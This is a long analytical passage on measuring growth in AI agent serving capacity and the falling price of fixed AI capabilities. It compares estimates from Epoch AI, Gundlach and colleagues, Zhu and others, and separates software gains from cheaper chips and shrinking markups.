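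Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, below the 4.6x growth of the total stock. If additions keep growing 3.3x a year, the stock's growth will fall towards that rate. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement, as a Rubin chip has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

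Rubin's arithmetic speed improves more than that, at least for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, against 15 quadrillion for a GB300. Peak FLOP/s understated the gain in agent capacity from Hopper to Blackwell and may overstate the gain from Blackwell to Rubin. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic also outpaced memory in earlier chips. Arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about four years to double, a gap engineers call the memory wall. So no fixed correction to FLOP/s will work for every period.

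### Benchmarks that replay agents' work

The index estimates capacity from specifications. Two benchmarks published in 2026 measure it by running recorded coding sessions on real hardware.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test built from sessions in which three open models fixed problems in public software projects. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. Simulated agents work through the sessions one step at a time, pausing after each tool call, typically for about a second, to stand in for the time the tool would take. Testers raise the number of agents in stages and record the system's total throughput and each agent's speed. They report throughput per chip, per megawatt and per dollar of rental cost. Most of the sessions are private so that manufacturers can't tune their systems to them.

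*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), SemiAnalysis' equivalent benchmark, replays 393 anonymised sessions in which the firm's own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with contexts of up to a million tokens. In the tests with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. That is about three times the mean input in AA-AgentPerf. A typical agent's workload therefore differs considerably between the two benchmarks, so a count of agents from one does not apply to the other.

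Replaying whole sessions shows why keeping the KV cache matters. Without it, the system must read the whole context again before an agent's next step, which could otherwise start almost at once. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s with 384 sessions at a time and found 91 per cent of the reusable context still in the chips' own memory. On eight B200s with 196 sessions, the figure was 73 per cent. The B300 has 50 per cent more memory, but the parameters take up the same space in both servers, so the B300 server had room for about twice as many tokens of context, 43 million against 22 million. The larger memory also costs more, and throughput per dollar was similar.

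Equipment outside the chip can make a large difference too. Nexithon Technologies reports that WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested eight B300s with 512 active coding sessions. When the chips could use only their own memory, 60 per cent of the prefill work went to reprocessing text. Adding shared storage for old caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7x. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a demanding workload, but AgentX shows the same mechanism.

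Short, uniform tests miss this. In tests with short, single requests, AMD's MI355X chip ran Kimi K3 on the day the model was released. But according to Quilici and colleagues, the same chip was "completely unusable" for long sessions during the first week with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program.

The benchmarks also show larger gaps between generations than the index does. Nvidia cites an AA-AgentPerf result in which a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro at a set minimum speed served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s did. A GB300 draws more power than an H200, so the ratio per chip would be even higher, while the index puts it at 8x. Nvidia picked a favourable case, but older chips do handle very large models poorly under strict speed requirements, because the parameters leave little memory for anything else. The gain from one generation to the next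 therefore depends on the model and the required speed as well as on the chip.

Neither benchmark tests whether the agents do good work. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes whether an agent can complete a task from whether the hardware can serve its requests. Replaying a session tests only the hardware.

### Choosing between raw compute and serving capacity

Raw computing power is the better measure for training and experiments. It also suits inference in which the model reads a lot of new text and writes little, such as sorting documents, because the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast that work runs. It is often the only measure available for long historical series and most individual companies.

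Serving capacity is the better measure for counting agents that work through long sessions, especially when the period includes a change of chip generation. The choice of measure also affects the share of computing power counted as inference, because a company can run models on its best inference chips and train on the rest. If a company's fleet had the same mix of chips as the world's in mid-2026 and it ran models only on its Blackwell chips, inference would use 50 per cent of its FLOP/s but 73 per cent of its agent capacity.

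Growth in a serving benchmark score over time includes software improvements. According to The Decoder, Nvidia reported that software alone raised a GB300 rack's throughput on DeepSeek R1 by 2.7x in six months. Wing describes an AMD chip whose output on one model rose from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second between February and May 2026 because of three changes to an open-source program. Multiplying benchmark growth by a compute efficiency gain that also includes better serving software would count these improvements twice. The index excludes software, so its growth rate is safer to combine with a separate estimate of software progress, provided that estimate measures how many fewer chips of the same type a task needs.

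For a workforce of long-context agents, 4.6x is the best available figure for hardware growth in the year to mid-2026. A projection from the end of 2026 should start no higher than 3.3x, the growth in newly sold capacity. For work limited by arithmetic, the 2.5x growth in chip sales is still the better starting point.

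## Measuring how fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Chips are one of the two growth factors, and gains in compute efficiency are the other. Outsiders can rarely measure these gains directly because few developers publish how much computing their models use. Developers do publish prices, so analysts start from the fall in price and then correct it to estimate the efficiency gain. Published estimates of the price fall range from less than 2x to 900x a year.

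### The procedure

1. Choose a test and a score on it.
2. Go through the models in order of release. Keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it.
3. Fit an exponential to the prices of the models kept, by regressing the logarithm of price on the date:

ln(price) = a − k × t

With t in years, the price falls by a factor of e^k each year, so a k of 2.3 means a 10x fall per year. The score should be well above the level expected from guessing and well below the maximum. Otherwise, chance differences between models determine which one counts as the cheapest.

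METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, calls the price of a fixed capability "expenditure at fixed score". It is finite only once some model can reach the score, so every such series begins then, usually at a high price.

The best-known application is *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025), by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. They used six tests, covering general knowledge, PhD-level science, mathematics (two tests), programming and people's preferences between chatbots. They measured price as the list price per million tokens, weighting input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens. Each threshold was a score with which a new model had set a record, and they kept a trend only if it had at least four prices.

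One of their trends tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the science test. Each question has four answer options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Cheapest model so far | Date | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | $1.49 |
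| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted line falls 40x a year. Dividing the first price by the last gives a 312-fold drop in 21 months, or about 27x a year. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 14 months, when the price fell roughly 130x a year. In the next seven months it went from 13 cents to 12. An exponential describes this series poorly, and extending the trend from May 2024 would have badly underestimated the December price.

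Across all the tests and thresholds, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The 900x figure is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. It comes from a regression on four prices over seven months of 2024, as the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 63-fold. The last of the four is again Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Without Phi 4, the next cheaper models in the dataset are DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same regression gives about 150x a year. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in 9 of the study's 21 trends, so the trends are far from independent, and a flaw in its scores would affect all nine.

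### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A model with a lower price per token than another can still cost more per answer if it writes many times as many tokens.

Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and writes 2,000 tokens to answer an exam question, so each answer costs 2 cents. A year later, a reasoning model reaches the same score at $2 per million tokens but writes 30,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs 6 cents. The cost per answer has tripled even though the price per token has fallen fivefold. A budget of $600 a day buys 30,000 answers from the older model but only 10,000 from the newer one. An analyst who divided spending by the token price would conclude that the AI workforce had grown fivefold, but the cheapest way to get an answer would still be the older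 model, at 2 cents.

To avoid this error, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by its token prices, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. Then they estimated this regression:

ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × t + error

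β₁ captures how much more a better score costs at any one time. The transformation of the score reflects how hard the last few points are to gain: a rise from 90 to 99 per cent counts for slightly more than a rise from 50 to 90. β₂ is the change in log cost over a year between models with the same score, so the price fall is e to the power −β₂. The method needs no threshold, which lets it use models of every quality. For the science test alone, Gundlach and colleagues had 138 prices from 93 models, whereas Epoch AI's price trends drew on 36 distinct prices for all six tests.

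They ran the regression once for all models and once for the best ones, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals, and a value below 1x means costs rose.

| Test | Best models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 3.8x (2.1x to 6.8x) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) | 7.0x (3.7x to 13.2x) |
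| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7x (0.7x to 32.2x) | 1.6x (0.4x to 6.9x) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the middle column as a price fall of 5x to 10x a year. The software estimate, arguably the most relevant to AI workers, is based on 13 prices and is consistent with no fall.

The rule for choosing the best models may also steepen the trend. In the first months of the data, a model has few predecessors to beat, so expensive models pass easily. Later models pass only if they are unusually good or cheap.

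Costs fall at different rates at different scores, but the regression fits a single rate to all of them. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the science results into score bands, the cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x in the lowest. The pooled 5.3x is therefore an average that depends on how many models of each quality are in the sample.

Another measure, the "cost of pass", which Erol and colleagues introduced in 2025, accounts for failed attempts. METR gives its formula as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs 10 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs under 6 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and in practice someone must also be able to recognise a correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues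 report that, by this measure, costs fell 24.5x a year on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 3.2x a year on the 2024 AIME competition. The 3.2x figure is for competition mathematics, even though that subject has the fastest fall in Gundlach and colleagues' own data.

Coding tests give higher figures. In WeirdML, a model writes code for 19 unusual machine-learning tasks and revises it after seeing the results. The cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is 64x a year. Getting GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents a task in June 2023 and 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in December 2024. That is a drop of about 430-fold, or 57x a year if measured up to the model's release. But the 0.14-cent price dates from mid-2025, and an open model can get cheaper after release as more companies offer it. Measured up to mid-2025,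 the drop is only 21x a year.

The statistical method matters almost as much. On WeirdML, regressing log cost on date gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33x price fall per year. Regressing date on log cost, which is equally defensible when the points scatter widely, gives 1.7 months, or 146x per year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of data, the same two regressions give 2.4 months and 1.0 month. A halving time of 1.0 month would mean a price fall of more than 3,000x per year, and a single year of data is too little to establish that.

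### Measurements from 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) compares two ways of getting about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were roughly three times as expensive, so the total cost fell only about 3x in eight months, or 5x a year. This is the reverse of the exam example, since the price of a token rose while the cost of the task fell. The article gives 5x to 10x a year as a very rough general rate.

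By September 2026 Epoch AI had a higher estimate of the fall, 13x a year, given in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI got the same result by tracking the cost of completed tasks since 2023. According to Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, they looked for the cheapest way to reach a score across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Including the settings matters because the same model on a low setting can be the cheapest way to reach an old score.

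Zhu's own estimate is far lower. It is a hedonic price index, the kind that statistical agencies use for computers, which uses a regression to separate the effect of quality on price from the effect of the date. Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 tests into one capability scale and matched it to list prices per token. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price at constant capability fell about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7x, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.1x to 2.4x. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale, with and without suspect tests, gave 1.4x to 2.4x.

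An index that follows each model's own price fell by only 7 per cent a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose. Buyers got more for their money because better models arrived at similar prices. An analyst who tracks what OpenAI charges for one named model will therefore miss almost all of the fall in the price of a fixed capability.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it fell. This is weak evidence against Emberson and Roodman's 13x, because Zhu had token counts only from mid-2026, applied them to earlier months, and had data for just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their dataset.

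*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by market position and price. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, falling by a factor of 1.9 and 1.6 a year respectively. Flagship prices showed almost no trend; the fitted curve has a halving time of 3.6 years but explains only 3 per cent of the variation, partly because the new reasoning models sold at high premiums. These figures are sometimes useful for budgeting, but they don't measure the price of a fixed capability. The flagship of 2026 can do far more than the flagship of 2023, so the price of what the 2023 model could do could have fallen steeply even if flagship prices stayed constant.

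Raw token prices are even less informative. Du finds a 600-fold drop from GPT-3 in 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) starts from the same model and finds a drop of only about 60-fold to GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. The second drop is smaller, despite the later end date, because the comparison ends with a more expensive model.

### Why the answers differ

| Estimate | Period | Unit and models | Price fall per year |
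|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | up to February 2025 | token, cheapest model at a score | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
| WeirdML | mid-2023 to mid-2025 | task, cheapest model at a score | about 64x |
| Korinek and McKelvey | recent years | token; answer | 35x; 16x |
| Emberson and Roodman | since 2023 | task, cheapest route to a score | about 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | whole test, best models | 5x to 10x |
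| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | token, all models | 1.7x |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | token, models in a market tier | 1.2x to 1.9x |

Part of the gap comes from pricing tokens instead of tasks, and there is no standard correction. Korinek and McKelvey found that answers were getting longer, which means a per-token figure overstates how fast the price of a task falls. In the FrontierMath comparison, however, a newer model used about an eighth of the tokens, so the per-token figure understates the fall. The only safe method is to count the tokens each model uses on the test being priced.

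The measured rate depends on the period studied, because prices fall in steps. In Zhu's index, half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A study that begins just before a large step and ends just after it will report a very fast trend.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their figure is lower than Epoch AI's partly because their data miss the technology's unusual early years. But when Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, its median rose from 50x to 200x, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The exceptional period seems to have been 2024. Du's index of quality per dollar supports this, since it rose 4.1x between the first and last quarters of 2024 and only 3.5 per cent over the following year. Epoch AI's series stops in early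 2025, soon after the rush of price cuts, while Gundlach and colleagues' data cover most of another year, which dilutes the effect of those cuts.

Studies of the cheapest models find faster price falls than studies of all models. Including every model cut Gundlach and colleagues' estimates by a third to two thirds. An OECD index cited by Zhu, which averages over many models and types of AI, fell about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4x a year. Epoch AI found a median fall of 50x a year over much the same period. The cheapest adequate model is the right one to follow when counting AI workers, because a company that wants many of them can choose it. Buyers do appear to move towards such models. For 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu's index fell 7x a year when every model counted equally and about 22x when heavily used models counted for more, though those records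 come from a single marketplace.

A larger sample generally gives a steadier estimate, as the effect of removing Phi 4 shows. But it doesn't correct for the rate varying with the score, which may be the most important difference. A new capability is expensive because its first supplier built the model to set a record. Within months, others reach the same score with smaller models designed to be cheap. Once a capability is old, there is little room left to cut the price. So the gap between 31x and 1.7x in Gundlach and colleagues' score bands may reflect the age of a capability as much as its kind.

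The most relevant estimates for AI labour track the lowest price of completing a task. Excluding the coding tests, most of them show that price falling by 5x to 16x a year. About 10x is a reasonable central figure for 2024 and 2025, for abilities that models had gained in the previous year or two. For work that models could already do cheaply in 2023, 2x is closer. Evidence for 2026 is thinner and points to slower falls, at least in the price of a token. All of these figures are falls in price, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about 3x a year to better software.

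### When a model does better on the test than at the work

Developers sometimes train on a test's questions by accident because the questions have leaked onto the web. They may also choose training material that resembles a well-known test. In both cases, a small, cheap model can reach GPT-4's score before it can do GPT-4's work, so the measured price drops too early. Epoch AI thought that developers had been using knowledge of tests to guide training more often since 2024, when its fastest price trends also began. In 2026, it said its earlier figures were probably "unusually vulnerable" to this problem.

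Zhu measured how much leaked questions could matter. Ten tests linked the older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could check nine of them for signs that older or newer models scored unexpectedly well or badly on the same test, and six showed a pattern consistent with leaked questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under one standard correction for measurement error, the yearly price fall dropped from 2.1x to 1.4x. The price trend depends on the measured distance between old and new models, which shrank, so a price series can be wrong even when everyone agrees which model is better.

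Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the fast price declines. WeirdML is an obscure test that developers have little reason to train for, and costs fell faster on it than on the famous tests. Using a new or private test alongside a popular one is still the best available check for contamination. If the price falls 30x on the popular test and 8x on the private one, 8x is the better estimate.

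Even when no questions have leaked, benchmark scores may overstate what cheap models can do. Developers often make these models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suspects that a model below some size can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however it's trained.

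### When the price is not the cost

List prices include the seller's profit or loss. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its own, R1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. But this assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit. If it was selling at a loss to win customers, R1's price understates the cost of running the model, just as o1's price may overstate it. Either way, part of the 27-fold difference comes from margins rather than efficiency, and margin cuts can't keep lowering prices indefinitely.

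Comparing open models with all models gives a rough idea of this effect's size. Any company can run an open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the chips. On competition mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 4.7x a year among the best open models and 11.7x a year when they included closed ones. On the science test the two figures were much closer, at 4.6x and 5.3x.

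Discounts cause errors in the other direction. Large customers negotiate private prices, and providers charge less for work that can wait and for text that the model has already processed. Zhu points out that if such discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than list prices. The discount for reused text matters most for agents, which resend a long context at every step. In SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions, the median request had over 200 input tokens for every output token, while Epoch AI's price series assumes three. Gundlach and colleagues included reused text in their software test, where it made up a significant part of the cost, but they had to apply current prices to past years because no historical record exists. The price trend is therefore among the least certain for long-running agents, the kind of AI worker that forecasters most want to count.

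### From test scores to paid work

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* finds that the budget models of mid-2026 matched the flagship models of three months earlier on most tests of professional and agentic work. If a budget model costs a tenth as much as the flagship, the price of that test performance fell tenfold in three months. But if the budget model takes a year to match the flagship in an actual job, the price of that job performance takes a year to fall by the same amount.

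Even the best models may lack the ability that a fixed test score seems to represent. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index of test results. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so there is not yet a price to track for doing those tasks at that standard, however fast the price of a high test score is falling.

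When a model does part of a job, someone often has to check and correct the result. METR mentions that GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, has measures that add the time and cost of expert review and rework to the cost of running the model. Suppose the cost of running the model on a task falls from $5 to 50 cents in a year, while the review still costs $20. The model is then ten times cheaper, but the total cost of the task falls only from $25 to $20.50, a factor of about 1.2.

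## Separating software gains from cheaper chips and thinner margins

The lowest price of completing a task fell about 10x a year in 2024 and 2025, but only part of that fall let the same chips do more work. The price of a task has three components:

price = computing power needed × cost per unit of computing power × markup

The markup is the price divided by the seller's cost. When all three fall, their yearly factors multiply:

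price fall = compute efficiency gain × gain in chip performance per dollar × fall in markup

Suppose a company charges $6 for a task, three times the $2 it spends on computing. A year later, its new model needs a third of the computing power, new chips supply 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, and competition has forced the company to charge only twice its cost. The task now costs the company 44 cents and its customers 89 cents. The price has fallen by a factor of 6.75 (3 × 1.5 × 1.5), but a unit of computing power does only three times as much work. An analyst who multiplied the growth in computing power by 6.75 instead of 3 would get a growth factor for the workforce that is 2.25 times too high.

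### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers the 24 AI chips for which it has both sales and price data. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as the same performance. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 49 per cent a year after inflation, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Published token prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the unadjusted rise of 45 per cent a year is a better comparison for them.

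Chip performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. A price study would ideally use the chip figure for the period it covers, although companies' computing costs change more slowly than the performance per dollar of new chips because companies keep running their older ones.

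Chip designers' profits also affect the index. Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, which include Nvidia's large margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar buys almost six times as much performance from Google's TPU v6e as from Nvidia's H100, and 2.3 times as much from Nvidia's GB300 as from the H100. A company can therefore cut its costs by moving its models from bought chips to its own, even if its software doesn't improve.

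### The 3x estimate

Gundlach and colleagues try to remove the markup by looking only at open models, whose prices competition should keep close to cost. For the best of these models, prices fell 4.6x a year on the science test and 4.7x a year on competition mathematics. They divide both figures by 1.43 to account for cheaper chips, which leaves yearly software gains of 3.2x (90 per cent interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x). They round both to 3x.

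Gundlach and colleagues take the 1.43 from Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), which they seem to have misread. A 30 per cent improvement is a factor of 1.30, but they treat it as a 30 per cent fall in cost, which is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. This happens to be close to Epoch AI's newer figure.

| Chip figure used | Yearly gain | Software gain, science | Software gain, mathematics |
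|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, as titled | 1.30x | 3.5x | 3.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.43x | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025, before inflation | 1.45x | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| Epoch AI, purchases in 2025 against 2024 | 1.91x | 2.4x | 2.5x |

The estimate depends more on which models are included than on which chip figure is used. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open model instead of only the best ones, the software gain drops to 1.9x a year on mathematics and 0.85x on science, which would mean that software got slightly worse. They suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed or abilities the test doesn't measure. The best models are still the right ones for a head count, but the 3x comes from only two exams. Nearly all the models with scores on the software-repair test were closed, so there is no comparable estimate for coding.

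An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoids the need for a chip index by comparing mid-2025 prices for models of different ages, all of which were by then running on current hardware. Among the cheapest open models within a band of scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the price per token fell 7x to 28x for each later year of release, or about 12x on average. A regression on models of all prices found a fall of only 3x to 4x a year. Because these are prices per token, the higher figures would overstate the fall in price per answer if newer models wrote longer answers.

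### Are open models sold near cost?

This method works even if open models sell above cost, as long as the markup stays the same. If every seller always added 50 per cent, the price would fall at the same rate as the cost. But if sellers had cut the markup from 50 to 10 per cent between April 2024 and November 2025, the period of the data, that cut would account for 1.2x a year of the fall in prices, and the true software gain would be about 2.6x.

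Competition may not set all these prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for the same open model varied considerably between sellers. The model's creator often charged more than independent hosts did, and some sellers charged more for faster answers. Using the cheapest seller reduces both problems, but that seller may be losing money to win customers. Shortages, by contrast, let sellers raise their markups, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If markups rise, prices will fall more slowly than costs, and the method will understate the software gain.

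If chips contributed 1.5x a year and software 3x, markups would have had to shrink 2.2x a year, or about fivefold in two years, for prices to fall 10x a year. Anthropic's reported margin of 40 per cent in 2025 corresponds to a markup of about 1.7. Two years earlier, the markup would have had to be more than 8, with computing costs of only 12 cents per dollar of revenue, which is hard to believe. Either the 10x overstates the fall, perhaps because cheap models do better on tests than at work, or closed developers improved their software faster than open ones did. A compute efficiency gain of 3x a year is a reasonable central estimate, but anything from 2x to 5x is plausible.

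### Does the chip index capture memory?

Epoch AI's index measures peak arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can be quite different because of memory and the links between chips. The index treats the H100 and the H200 as one product, although an H200 can serve about three times as many agents as an H100. By the index, a GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as either. Li estimates that a GB300 serves eight times as many agents as an H200, so even at twice the price it would serve four times as many per dollar.

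An analyst who divides by the index therefore attributes some of the gains from better memory to software. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run long-context agents grew about 1.8 times as much as its peak computing power. Multiplying 1.49 by 1.8 suggests that hardware cut the cost of running agents by roughly 2.6x or 2.7x that year. This figure is rough because it combines an index of new purchases with one for all chips in place. If the price of agents' work fell 5x with steady markups, the software gain would be 3.4x using the arithmetic index but only about 1.9x using the adjusted one. The error is probably smaller for the 3x estimate, since exam questions are short and need little memory for context.

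### Where the software gain comes from

A task takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter per token, so developers can save compute by using fewer active parameters or fewer tokens. They can also pay less for each operation.

One way to use fewer parameters is to train a smaller model on more text. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, training a model to a given level of performance takes the least compute at about 20 tokens per parameter, ignoring the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens, and a model half the size needs 8 trillion tokens to match it. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, training the larger model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the smaller one takes twice that. The smaller model saves 100 billion FLOP on every token it processes, so it recovers the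 extra training compute after 12 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models produced about 20 trillion tokens a day in 2025.

Developers can also make a smaller model by distilling a larger one. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters. The reduction in size alone cuts the compute per token by a factor of about 1.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that distillation explains most of the 3x a year. As the largest models improve, developers can distil them into better small models, which reach scores that used to require a large one. If this is right, the gain depends on someone continuing to train better large models.

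A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of about 1 trillion, so it needs about 3 per cent of the arithmetic that using all of them would take. The saving over a conventional model of the same quality is much smaller, because that model would have far fewer than 1 trillion parameters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain in training efficiency at 2x to 3x. The chips must still hold every parameter in memory, which limits the saving when few users share a copy.

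Lower numerical precision makes each operation cheaper because chips have less data to store and move, and many can also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits each and 500 GB at 4 bits. Engineers have to keep the rounding from damaging the model's answers. Analysts can easily count this gain twice. If a new chip supports 4-bit arithmetic and engineers adapt a model to use it, the hardware team may report a faster chip while the software team reports a more efficient model. Epoch AI's chip index adjusts for the number of bits, so the software estimate includes the gain from switching to shorter numbers. An analyst who measures growth in computing power by each chip's fastest 4-bit speed would have to remove that gain from the software estimate. Gains from better serving software, including speculative decoding, also need to be counted only once.

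Finally, a model can reach the same answer with less reasoning. In Epoch AI's comparison on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 needed about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini, probably because a more capable model uses fewer tokens on approaches that fail. But reasoning can also get longer. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models gave a gain equivalent to roughly a tenfold saving in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. The gain came partly from generating much more text for each answer, which raises the cost of running the models.

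There is no reliable breakdown of the 3x by mechanism. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost per parameter fell relatively little for the better models, which suggests that most of their gain came from using fewer active parameters. Estimates for separate mechanisms also overlap. For example, a developer may distil a large model into a small one and also train it for longer than usual. Multiplying the standard estimates for these two methods would double-count much of the reduction in size.

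### The link with training

Several of these mechanisms use extra training to make a model cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the simple rule that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. Effective training compute is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better training methods. It doubles if developers use twice as much computing power, or if better methods make the same computing power twice as effective.

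A model by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI shows where such a rule could come from. Let f(T, I) be the output of AI systems that developers train with compute T and run with compute I. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions. Doubling I doubles output, because it pays for twice as many copies. And developers can cut training compute by a factor x without losing output if they raise inference compute by x^c:

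f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I × T^c). Since output is proportional to inference compute, this gives:

output = constant × I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In that case, doubling T doubles the output from each unit of inference compute, which is the same as halving the running cost. Doubling both T and I quadruples output. If c were 0.5, doubling T would cut the running cost by a factor of only 1.4. Developers can usually make this trade only over a few orders of magnitude.

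The scaling laws suggest a weaker link between training efficiency and running efficiency. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D is 20 × N, training compute is 120 × N², so N grows with the square root of training compute. Suppose better methods reach the same ability with a quarter of the training compute, and the developer shrinks the model and its training data in equal proportion. The new model has half the parameters and needs half as much compute to run. A 4x gain in training efficiency therefore gives a 2x gain in running efficiency, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's rule would give 4x.

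The two results differ because they assume different uses of the gain. In the square-root case, the developer uses part of it to train with less compute. Under the rule, the developer keeps training compute the same and uses the whole gain to make the model cheaper to run. The square-root result also holds only if better methods save parameters and training data equally. Ho and his co-authors tried to split past gains between the two and found that most came from using data more efficiently, which doesn't by itself shrink a model. Epoch AI gives this finding little weight because its uncertainty was very wide and small changes to the method could reverse it.

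The rule is a poor description of what developers have done recently. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. With c equal to 1, that growth alone could have cut running costs 5x a year without better methods, yet the measured gain from all sources is about 3x. Developers seem to have used much of the extra training compute to make models more capable. The rule describes an option they have only partly used, so it probably overestimates recent gains.

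### Estimates of catch-up efficiency

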